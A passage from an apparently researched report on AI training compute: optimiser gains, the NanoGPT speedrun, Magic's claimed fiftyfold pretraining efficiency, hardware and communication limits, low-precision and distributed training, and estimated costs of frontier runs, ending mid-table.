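| Wen and colleagues | Muon | 1.4 falling to 1.1 | Shrinks |
| Qiu and colleagues | Muon, SOAP, Shampoo | About 1.4 | Steady |
| Hägele and colleagues | Muon | 1.55 | Steady |
| Hägele and colleagues | Modified Muon | About 2 | Steady |
| Ferbach and colleagues | ADANA | Up to 1.4 | Grows |

Muon's gain is probably real and roughly constant when developers tune its settings properly. Several companies have adopted it for very large models, such as Microsoft's 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2.

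### The NanoGPT speedrun

Some optimisers, including Muon, became known through the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text as fast as possible, using eight H100s. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the starting program took 45 minutes. The record fell to about three minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds that autumn. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that reached 95.2 seconds, and Backlist (2026), a site that collects social media posts, lists a record of 77.34 seconds from June 2026.

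The contest meets several conditions of a fair test, because it fixes the target, chips and scoring text, and the running time includes any extra work a method adds. But some of the 35-fold speed-up comes from using the chips better, so it is not a 35-fold compute-equivalent gain. Aster, for example, saved its 1.6 seconds by loading data from memory more efficiently and not repeating calculations.

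One track of the contest counts training steps instead of seconds, which largely removes the effect of faster software. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents made about 10,000 runs on this track and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. With so many attempts at one small task, some of this 2% reduction may come from settings that suit only that task.

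The contest's main weakness is that it tests only one, very small scale. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s perform about 2.4 × 10^17 operations in 77 seconds. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used roughly 13 million times as many.

Some of the methods carry over to larger models. The Chinese company Moonshot used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, one of the largest open models. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy says that many recent improvements to nanochat, which matches GPT-2 cheaply, also came from the speedrun. Settings carry over less well. According to nanochat's documentation on Mintlify, Karpathy had tuned a batch size of 0.5 million tokens on a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with 1 million. Semenov and colleagues also warn that methods that do best in short runs may not do best in long ones. In their tests with small batches, a version of Muon was ahead after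 1 billion tokens, but AdEMAMix overtook it in longer runs.

### Magic's claim of a fiftyfold gain

Even the best optimisers cut compute only by a factor of about two, so a much larger gain would have to combine many improvements. The American startup Magic says it has done this. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro (the model after pretraining but before post-training) with about 50 times less compute.

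Magic attributes its efficiency gains to tens of changes to the network, the optimiser, the training objective and the data. Its matching run used 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of GPT-3's pretraining compute, and cost around $0.5 million. Another run used ten times more compute, cost about $4 million and produced a model that beat every open base model tested. Magic estimates that matching that model's performance with DeepSeek's recipe would cost over $100 million.

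The comparison uses bits per byte on three kinds of text: code from Magic and from private collections it bought from other startups, recent research papers with few citations, and solutions to private mathematics problems. Magic generated the solutions with the model Kimi K3 and filtered them for correct answers. For each kind of text, Magic fitted a curve of loss against compute to its own runs, then used the curve to estimate how much compute its recipe would need to match each open model.

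| Text | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 29× | 48× | 31× | 47× |
| Research papers | 24× | 45× | 41× | 35× |
| Mathematics solutions | 72× | 127× | 58× | 15× |

Magic took unusual care with some parts of the test. It removed any test document that shared a 96-character passage with its training data or was too similar to it overall. It prepared the test documents with different text-extraction software from the one used for training, so that its models could not benefit from having learned that software's quirks. It also found faults in programs that run the open models, which could have made those models look worse than they are. Another company, Fireworks, checked the open models' scores at Magic's request. Any test text that the open models had already seen would favour them over Magic's models.

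The test also covers four scales, from about 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, and has a clearly stated target. It deals less well with how closely the scoring text resembles each model's training text and with what counts as the baseline.

### How much of the gain is data?

Magic chooses its training text to build a model for programming and AI research, and removing copied passages does not change that focus. If Magic used 60% of its compute on code and DeepSeek used 20%, for example, Magic would get three times as much training on code from the same total compute, even with identical methods.

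The results vary by subject, which suggests that data plays a large part. Magic reports gains over DeepSeek V4 Pro of 120-fold on computer science papers, 48-fold on engineering, 29-fold on physics and 21-fold on mathematics. A better optimiser or network would not obviously help so much more with computer science than with mathematics.

Magic also tested knowledge in 167 narrower domains, using documents that another company's model had reworded so that memorised sentences would help less. It compared its recipe with the best open model in each domain. The recipe does worse in areas to which Magic deliberately gives less weight, such as local news, sports and facts about well-known people, and in some of them the best open model is more efficient. The recipe is therefore not 50 times more efficient at pretraining in general, though this may not matter to a company that mainly wants a programming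 model.

The multipliers also look smaller when expressed as differences in loss. Between Magic's two largest runs, compute rose about tenfold, but the loss on private code fell only from 0.202 to 0.194. At that rate, Magic's recipe would reach about 0.188 with all of DeepSeek V4 Pro's compute, compared with DeepSeek's 0.202. The 48-fold gain therefore corresponds to a loss about 7% lower at equal compute. Training text that happens to suit the test could account for much of that difference.

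The mathematics result is especially hard to interpret because Kimi K3 wrote the solutions, so the test partly measures how well a model predicts Kimi K3's style. A model trained on a lot of similar machine-written reasoning would score well for that reason alone.

### The choice of baseline

Like other leading developers, DeepSeek chose to train on far more text than the Chinchilla proportions call for, rather than aim for the lowest loss for its compute. V4 Pro used 33 trillion tokens, or about 675 for each active parameter. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a run with the best proportions would have reached the same loss with about a third of the compute. The formula describes ordinary transformers, so this is only a rough guide for a mixture-of-experts model. But if Magic's runs were closer to the best proportions, DeepSeek's choice could account for a factor of up to three in the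 comparison.

Outsiders cannot check this because Magic gives only the total compute of its runs, not their parameter counts or amounts of text. Magic applies the 6ND rule to every model, which keeps the comparison consistent but leaves out any compute spent on synthetic data.

The open models are also not the strongest possible baselines. Magic cites evidence that Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark are 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. If those factors also applied to Magic's private code, its 31-fold gain over Kimi K2 would shrink to about 12-fold over Kimi K3 and 9-fold over Muse Spark, which would still be remarkable for a small company.

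### From a base model to a finished product

The model users see has been trained further after pretraining. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, DeepSeek trained separate experts in different fields, partly with reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into a single model. A comparison of pretraining loss doesn't reflect these later steps.

Magic ran a short period of reinforcement learning and tested the resulting models on 400 private competition problems. The model whose pretraining loss was close to DeepSeek V4 Pro's solved 31% of them, compared with 65% for DeepSeek's finished model. Magic notes that the other developers presumably used orders of magnitude more compute for reinforcement learning, so the gap does not show that its base model is worse. Magic's larger model scored above 90% on the 2026 AIME after reinforcement learning that used about 0.2% as much compute as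 its pretraining.

On Magic's tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra's base model was generally better than DeepSeek V4 Pro's. This surprised Magic because the finished Nemotron does poorly on benchmarks, and Magic suspects its post-training was weaker. If so, a developer could match DeepSeek's base model with little compute and still need much more compute and skill to match its finished model.

### Evidence that would settle such claims

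The quickest check would be for Magic to let outsiders measure the probabilities its models assign to text. Researchers could then score the models on documents written after both companies finished training, about subjects neither company chose.

An experiment like Patel and Han's would show where the gain comes from. Magic has already trained its design on its own data, so it would need only three more runs: its design on a public dataset such as the one from DataComp-LM, and a well-tuned standard transformer on each of the two datasets. At the price implied by its $0.5 million run, these would cost a little under $100,000 at 10^22 FLOP. If the standard transformer did nearly as well as Magic's design on Magic's data, most of the gain would come from the data.

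Testing a claim about finished products requires a different target, such as the total compute needed to solve 65% of the competition problems. Magic and an outside group could each post-train their preferred base model with the same reinforcement-learning budget, then publish their scores and all the compute they used, including any for synthetic data.

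## How chips, memory and networks limit the compute that can be used

Magic's comparison, like most efficiency claims, counts operations. But developers pay for chip time, and two runs with the same training compute can take very different amounts of chip time. Utilisation was about 40% in DeepSeek-V3's run and 21% in the Beam run, largely because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

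### Arithmetic and memory

A chip stores most of its numbers in memory that is separate from its arithmetic circuits. To run at full speed, it has to use each number many times per fetch.

NVIDIA's B300 has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, or 1,125 trillion pairs of one multiplication and one addition. Its memory can move about 8 trillion bytes per second, or 4 trillion 16-bit numbers. To reach its peak, the chip must therefore perform about 281 pairs of operations for every number moved.

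Most of the arithmetic in training consists of matrix multiplication. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes MNK pairs. At best, it means reading the two matrices once and writing the result once, which moves MK + KN + MN numbers. Dividing one by the other gives

pairs per number moved = 1/(1/M + 1/N + 1/K)

For square matrices with sides of length M, this is M/3, so M must be at least 844 to keep a B300 busy. The same calculation in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives 896 for the H100 with 8-bit numbers.

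The formula's result depends mostly on the shortest side. If a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs processes only 16 tokens at a time, the formula gives about 16 pairs per number, and the B300 runs at less than 6% of its peak. Dividing work among more chips tends to produce thin matrices like these.

A faster chip can widen the gap between computing speed and the speed of memory and networks. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt et al., 2024) compares the same training job on A100s and H100s, using the best setup found for each. The H100 has 3.2 times the A100's peak speed, but its memory is only 1.7 times as fast and its links to nearby chips 1.5 times as fast. Utilisation fell from 60% on the A100s to 41% on the H100s, so the H100 was about 2.2 times as fast in practice.

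### Dividing the work among chips

On a single chip, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would have taken about 300 years. Developers have four main ways to divide such a job.

| Method | What each chip handles | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of the text, with the whole model | Corrections to the parameters, once per batch |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of every matrix | Partial results, in every layer |
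| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Results passed from one group of layers to the next |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Data for each token, to and from its expert |

In data parallelism, each chip receives about two numbers per parameter for every batch, regardless of the number of chips. For a model with 7 billion parameters stored in 16 bits, that is 28 gigabytes. The exchange adds little time if it happens while the chip is still calculating. In the common "sharded" version, each chip permanently stores only part of the model and fetches the rest when needed. This saves memory but requires extra exchanges, which slow down as the cluster grows.

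The communication in tensor parallelism is harder to overlap with computation because a chip needs the combined result before it can start the next layer. Developers therefore try to keep tensor parallelism within a group of chips connected by very fast links. That group has eight chips in an H100 machine and 72 in NVIDIA's newer NVL72 racks.

In pipeline parallelism, later chips have nothing to do until the first results reach them. Developers reduce the wait by cutting each batch into pieces and sending them through one after another. With p groups of layers and m pieces, the idle share of the time is

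(p − 1)/(p − 1 + m)

When a model's layers are split across eight groups of chips and each training batch is split into eight pieces, the chips are idle 47% of the time. Splitting the batch into 32 pieces reduces this to 18%, but smaller pieces produce thinner matrices, which chips tend to process less efficiently. A newer schedule can remove all the idle time by postponing part of the backward calculation, but it needs about twice as much memory.

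Mixture-of-experts networks have a similar problem. If a router spreads tokens evenly over 64 experts and picks one for each token, each expert processes only 1/64 of the batch. The network saves operations, but the chips may perform the remaining ones less efficiently, so training time can fall by a smaller factor than the compute-equivalent gain.

Each method becomes more costly the further a developer pushes it, so large runs combine several.

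### The largest useful batch

A larger batch allows more chips to work at once without making their matrices too thin. However, its benefit is limited. A batch gives an estimate of how the parameters should change, and once that estimate is accurate, more text hardly improves it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

progress per update = (largest possible progress)/(1 + S/b)

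where b is the batch size and S measures how much the estimate varies from one piece of text to another. When b equals S, an update makes half the largest possible progress. Quadrupling the batch raises this to 80%, so the developer uses four times as much compute for 1.6 times as much progress. Researchers call the point where returns start to fall quickly the critical batch size.

The critical batch size rises as a model improves, but the rate is uncertain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with training compute to the power of 1/6, while DeepSeek's researchers reported a power of 0.33. With a thousand times more training compute, the batch could be about 3 times as large under the first rule and about 10 times as large under the second.

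### Utilisation in larger clusters

Fernandez and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter transformer with sharded data parallelism on 8 to 2,048 H100s, giving every chip the same amount of text. Up to 128 chips, most communication took place during calculation and slowed training little. From 128 to 2,048 chips, each chip processed 37% fewer tokens per second, so 16 times as many chips did only 10 times as much work. Power use per chip fell by just 6%, so each token took about 50% more energy.

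Adding tensor parallelism in groups of two or four chips raised the speed of the 2,048-chip cluster by up to 53%, recovering most of the loss.

Using more chips to finish a fixed job sooner was less efficient. With the total batch held at 32 texts, utilisation fell from 40% to less than 15% as the number of chips rose from 16 to 256. The larger cluster had 16 times as many chips but was less than six times as fast, even with the best division of work for each size. This batch was very small, but utilisation also fell by more than 30% in tests of models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on 512 to 2,048 chips.

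Newer evidence comes from MLPerf Training, a set of public tests that measure how fast a system trains a model to a target quality (MLCommons, *Benchmark Suite Results*). In the November 2026 round, NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin, finished the DeepSeek-V3 test in 16 minutes on 256 chips and about 4 minutes on 1,024. Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that this is 97% of perfect scaling. The test covers only a tiny part of a full training run.

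Much larger clusters still lose a lot of efficiency. In June 2026, NVIDIA reported finishing the same test in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s, the previous generation of chip. In November, 1,024 GB300s took 8.03 minutes, so eight times as many chips were only about four times as fast. The comparison is rough because the November system may have had better software, and the larger cluster may have used larger batches and so needed more text to reach the target.

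### Where a three-month run stops growing

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a three-month training run could become with 2024 technology. The absolute limit comes from delays that extra chips cannot remove. Even a tiny matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds on an A100, and sending its result to another chip takes a few more. They assume the two steps take 9 microseconds in total.

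In their simplified network, each of L blocks requires two multiplications in sequence going forward and two going backward. An update therefore takes at least 4Ls seconds. Training N parameters on the Chinchilla-recommended 20N tokens, in batches of b tokens, takes 20N/b updates. So

shortest training time = 4Ls × 20N/b = 80LsN/b

With 100 blocks, batches of 4 million tokens and three months of training, a model can have at most about 430 trillion parameters (N). Training it on 20N tokens takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N², or about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Under these assumptions, a larger run could not finish in three months, however many chips it used.

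Utilisation starts to fall long before that. For H100 clusters, it is estimated to drop below 80% of what one chip can sustain at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which is about 40 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Beyond that point, each chip's share of the work is so small that moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. Starting from Grok 4's compute, frontier runs would reach that point in 2.3 years at fivefold annual growth, or 2.9 years at 3.6-fold growth.

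The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, especially about batch size:

| Change to the assumptions | Compute at which utilisation starts to fall (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^28 |
| Delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| Links as fast between machines as within them | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both of these improvements | 5 × 10^31 |
| Batch size grows as DeepSeek reported | 3 × 10^33 |

The fast links now join 72 chips instead of eight, so the limit has probably already risen. But the calculation assumes that chips never fail, and failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the last row of the table rather optimistic. Physical limits are unlikely to stop growth in the next few years, but keeping utilisation high will require better networks or larger batches.

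In the simplified calculation, both limits grow with the square of the training time, so a six-month run could be four times as large as a three-month one.

### The longest worthwhile run

Training for longer has its own cost. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting earlier allows more training, but it commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a rate of g a year, a run that lasts t years has an effective compute proportional to

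t × e^(−gt)

The slope of this expression is e^(−gt) × (1 − gt), which is zero when t = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that each year methods improve threefold and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and a best run length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Frontier runs are on course to reach this limit around 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

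Faster progress in methods would shorten the optimal training run. The optimal length is 5.7 months if the compute needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year, and 4.6 months if it falls tenfold. But a run half as long as the optimal one still gives 82% as much effective compute, so a company may reasonably prefer to release its model several months earlier.

Epoch AI leaves growing budgets out of this calculation because developers can add newly bought chips during a run. If developers can also adopt better methods partway through, longer runs become more attractive. Shorter runs need more chips at once, and more communication between them, to reach the same total compute.

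### Fewer bits per number

Storing numbers in fewer bits speeds up both arithmetic and data movement. Going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. According to NVIDIA, going from 8 bits to 4 doubles it again on Blackwell chips and triples it on Blackwell Ultra chips such as the B300. The B300's 4-bit peak is therefore about six times its 16-bit peak.

The saving for a whole run is smaller, because some steps need higher precision. If three quarters of the time goes to multiplications that become three times as fast, the whole run becomes only twice as fast.

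Fewer bits also mean more rounding, since four bits can represent only 16 different values. Developers limit the damage by dividing numbers into small blocks and storing a scale for each block. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, treat the remaining damage as a reduction in the model's effective size. For the parameters alone, their formula is

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

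where P is the number of bits and γ is a fitted constant. If γ is 2.7, a model keeps 95% of its effective parameters at 8 bits and 77% at 4 bits. Under the Chinchilla formula, the 4-bit run then needs 1/0.77, or about 1.3, times as many operations to reach the same loss. If the chip performs them several times as fast, low precision still saves a lot of time. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training a larger model with fewer bits may often be the best use of compute.

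Extrapolating this formula to very few bits is risky. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula fitted low-precision runs poorly, and that beyond a certain amount of text, more training makes a low-precision model worse. Larger models, more bits and smaller blocks all raise that limit. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a model after normal training hurts it more the longer it has been trained.

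In practice, 8-bit training reduces model quality very little. Before training DeepSeek-V3 largely with 8-bit arithmetic, its developers compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on two smaller models, and the losses stayed within 0.25% of each other. In 2026, *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* cited low-precision training runs on trillions of tokens that lost no accuracy, though it described the understanding of such runs as mostly empirical.

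The evidence for 4-bit training is more mixed. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss was within 1% of an 8-bit version's for most of the run, but the gap widened to about 1.5% near the end. Closing this 1.5% gap would take a model almost twice as large, by the corrected Chinchilla formula, which would cancel much of the gain in speed. Yet both versions scored 62.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so the practical harm may be smaller than the loss suggests.

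In 2025, NVIDIA met MLPerf's required accuracy using 4-bit arithmetic. In June 2026, AMD used its own 4-bit recipe for the two language-model tests it entered (AMD, 2026). *SemiAnalysis：谷歌TPU杀入英伟达腹地* (卜), a report on inference tests, notes that Google's Ironwood chip has no 4-bit circuits.

### Training across distant sites

Links between data centres are much slower than links within them. Suppose two sites train a model with 10 billion parameters over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Sending one 16-bit number per parameter takes 16 seconds. If each update takes 5 seconds to calculate and the sites exchange results after every update, they spend about three quarters of their time waiting. If they exchange results only once every 100 updates, they spend about 3% of their time waiting.

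A method called DiLoCo relies on this kind of occasional exchange. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many updates, and then the sites combine their changes. To test whether the copies drift apart and learn less well, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fitted separate scaling laws to DiLoCo and ordinary data parallelism. The laws predicted that in many settings DiLoCo would reach a lower loss on the same amount of text. Training runs on models with 4 and 10 billion parameters confirmed this, using less than a hundredth of the usual communication.

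These models are small by frontier standards, and each site still needs enough chips to hold and train a full copy. Open projects have gone somewhat further. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens across three continents. In March 2026, the developers of Covenant-72B released the 72-billion-parameter model, which they had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and called it the largest run of this kind. Training it took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute.

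Companies with fast private networks can spread a training run over several sites without changing the training method, so no single site has to supply all the power and chips. Google trained its 2023 model Gemini Ultra in several data centres that exchanged results after every update.

### How different chips compare

In the November 2026 MLPerf round, NVIDIA (2026) reported that Vera Rubin was twice as fast per chip as the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast on the other six tests. One of these was a new test of reinforcement learning on a model with 397 billion parameters. Google (2026) published ten results, some on its own Ironwood chips and some on NVIDIA's. 东方财富网's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026) gives Google's Ironwood result for reinforcement learning.

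| Test | Chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 Vera Rubin | 4.14 | 4,200 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 GB300 | 8.03 | 8,200 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,024 Vera Rubin | 10.44 | 10,700 |
| Reinforcement learning | 640 Ironwood | 18.02 | 11,500 |

On reinforcement learning, Google's chips needed only about 8% more chip time than NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's cluster was larger, which usually lowers the speed of each chip, so NVIDIA's advantage would probably be greater if the clusters were the same size. Google generated answers and trained on them at the same time, so its training chips spent less than 3% of their time waiting. Neither result shows which chip is the better purchase, because the chips differ in price and power use. Companies also choose which tests to enter and tune their software for those tests.

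Full training runs show more clearly that frontier-scale training doesn't require NVIDIA's chips. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPU chips. Anthropic has committed to buying more than a million TPUs, according to 卜. Amazon built Anthropic a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips in 2025, though Anthropic also uses these chips to run finished models.

Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 of its Ascend chips. This took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, three times DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. For a later mixture-of-experts model, Huawei reported 30% utilisation on about 6,000 Ascend chips, not far below DeepSeek's figure.

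### The hardware lottery

All these chips are built mainly to multiply large matrices. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best idea.

Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them slowly, and the field advanced quickly only after it adopted graphics chips. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Anyone who had judged neural networks by their speed on the older machines would have underrated them.

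The same could be true of today's alternatives to the transformer. Hooker mentions capsule networks, an image-recognition design whose operations are hard to express as large matrix multiplications. If one design runs at 40% utilisation and another at 10%, the second takes four times as long to perform the same number of operations, so it would need a fourfold compute-equivalent gain to match the first. It would also be harder to improve, since researchers could run only a quarter as many experiments in the same chip time.

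This makes the transformer's success weaker evidence that it learns more from each operation than any possible rival. But it doesn't explain why LSTMs still did worse than transformers at equal compute. Researchers can also adapt designs to the chips, as they did by using linear updates in modern recurrent layers.

Fernandez and colleagues conclude that scaling laws should account for communication as well as operations. A developer choosing between two designs could plot loss against chip time for each, on the cluster that will train the final model. These curves would be valid only for that hardware and software, so researchers who want to know how well a design learns still need to count operations.

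## What hardware budget each level of capability needs

Operation counts, chip speeds and rental prices together give the cost of a training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, use the formula

cost = FLOP/(peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the leading open-weight models of 2026, makes a good example because DeepSeek published what the calculation needs. (Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model.) It has about 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took

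6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

A B300 at 30% utilisation performs 675 trillion operations per second, or 5.8 × 10^19 a day. The run would therefore take about 166,000 chip-days, which is 81 days on 2,048 chips. At $5 per chip-hour, it would cost $20 million.

The costs given here assume 30% utilisation and a rent of $5 per chip per hour, which together give a price of about $2.06 per 10^18 FLOP. Denain and Wu assume older H800 chips, pretraining utilisation of 15% to 35%, and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Those ranges give prices from $1.20 to $5.60 per 10^18 FLOP, so a real developer might pay from a little over half the costs given here to almost three times as much.

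### From GPT-2 to the frontier

The chip counts and costs below are all estimates and use the same assumptions as the example. They cover one successful run.

| Level | Original run (FLOP) | Recent run at that level (FLOP) | B300s and time, recent run | Cost, recent run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 × 10^21, estimated | 3.5 × 10^19, estimated | 1 for 14 hours | $70 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23, disclosed | 1.2 × 10^22, from disclosed figures | 8 for 26 days | $25,000 |
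| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25, estimated | 3 × 10^23, estimated | 256 for 20 days | $0.6 million |
| Leading open-weight model of 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 9.7 × 10^24, from disclosed figures | Same run | 2,048 for 81 days | $20 million |
| Frontier of late 2026, most Claude models | Under 10^26, disclosed | Same runs | Up to 19,000 for 90 days | Up to $210 million |
| Frontier of late 2026, GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26, estimated | Same run | 180,000 for 90 days | $1.9 billion |

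Karpathy's nanochat recently reached GPT-2's level for $73, which pays for about 24 hours on one H100 at $3 an hour. At 40% utilisation, that is 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU. A smaller model from the DataComp-LM project, with 7 billion parameters and 276 billion training tokens, scored 51% in 2024. The project's data filter may favour exam-like pages, so this lead probably overstates the model's general ability.

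OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, gives an estimate of the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level. It scores 85% on MMLU, compared with 86% for GPT-4. OpenAI reported that a larger model in the same family took 2.1 million H100-hours to train and that gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer. At 40% utilisation, about 210,000 H100-hours is 3 × 10^23 FLOP. But gpt-oss-20b generates long reasoning before it answers, and it stores fewer facts than GPT-4 because it is small. OpenAI also used techniques from its most advanced models, and the estimate excludes the compute used to develop those models.

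In these examples, the compute needed to reach GPT-3's level fell about 2.2-fold a year, and the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level fell almost sixfold a year. Both rates are within the range of published efficiency estimates. OpenAI and DataComp-LM weren't trying to reach an old level as cheaply as possible, so a developer who did try could probably spend less. Magic claims to have matched V4 Pro's base model for around $0.5 million. If that result held generally, it would cut the cost in the fourth row by a factor of 40.

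Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's database, reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimate in it, almost double Grok 4's.

### How training costs have changed

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates what developers spent on chips and energy for their final training runs. It spreads the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and counts only the share each run used. By this estimate, the cost of the most expensive models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024, and GPT-4 cost about $40 million.

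If that trend had continued, a frontier run would have cost about $860 million when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. The $1.9 billion in the table is higher partly because it is based on rental prices, which include the chip owner's profit.

Later figures from Epoch AI can support a faster trend. Epoch estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. With chips becoming about 30% more cost-effective each year, that implies costs grow about 3.8-fold a year. But GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is only 47 times that of GPT-4, which came out three and a half years earlier. That is threefold growth a year in compute and 2.3-fold in cost, close to the older trend. The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting point, and the newest compute figures are the least certain.

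The 30% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, the price of an operation halves about every 2.6 years, so cheaper chips offset only a small part of the growth in training runs.

Rental prices don't always fall as hardware improves. According to the same analysis, the price of a chip-hour rose about 30% in 2026 because compute was scarce, which would cancel roughly a year of improvement for anyone who rents. Large buyers paid more too. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs in the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion of short-term commitments. These cost markedly more than the same computing power under multi-year contracts, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, a Chinese news report on the company's filing.

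### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

In December, Kaplan gave a limit of 10^26 FLOP for most 2026 Claude models. This is one of the few compute figures a leading developer has disclosed, and it means that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high.

Public databases offer little to check such estimates against. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI uses a developer's own figure where one exists and estimates the rest. About half of the 1,102 notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The seven highest figures are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google.

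One outsider has shown how his own estimate went wrong. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov explains that he had guessed the size of Anthropic's Opus 4 models from what it costs to serve them and the profit Anthropic makes. He then assumed a ratio r of training tokens to active parameters. Since D = rN,

C = 6N × rN = 6rN²

With 650 billion active parameters and a ratio of 120, the formula gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he lowered the size to about 450 billion and the ratio to 60, which gives 7.3 × 10^25. The estimate fell fourfold because he halved the ratio and the formula squares the size, which fell by a factor of 1.4. Both estimates are guesses, and he only adjusted the second to fit a published limit.

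An error like this also distorts trends. Suppose a database shows training compute growing fivefold a year for four years, but its early figures are right and its latest ones are four times too high. The true growth is then about 3.5-fold a year. The disclosure covers one company, so it doesn't show that the figures for GPT-6 Astra or Grok 4 are also too high. If the GPT-6 Astra figures were too high by the same factor, its training run would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $480 million.

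Nesov also lowered his forecast for a frontier pretraining run in 2027 from 6 × 10^27 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^27. The hardware budget hardly changes, because the first figure assumed 8-bit arithmetic and the second assumes 16-bit. He estimates that NVIDIA's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16 bits, so the two runs would take about equally long on those chips. Epoch AI's database doesn't adjust for number format, so two entries with the same number of operations can represent very different amounts of chip time.

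The disclosure also matters for California's SB 53, a 2025 AI safety law that defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Some very capable models may now fall outside that definition, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. In June 2026, Anthropic had proposed that lawmakers lower the threshold to 10^25 operations. DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining alone would still fall just short of that.

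backslashN sees a similar problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a dangerous model takes less compute than the planners assumed, someone could train it on a cluster too small for anyone to watch. Nesov thinks this depends on where the dangerous capabilities appear. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods could reproduce it with a third as much. That would still take about 19,000 B300s for three months, which would be hard to hide.

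### The research behind the final run

A developer needs to budget for much more than the final training run. Before that run, companies train many smaller models to find out which ideas work, generate synthetic data, and train some models they never release. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with total spending on research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both figures for OpenAI are estimates. For MiniMax and Z.ai, the total comes from their IPO documents, and the portion spent on final runs is an estimate.

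| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
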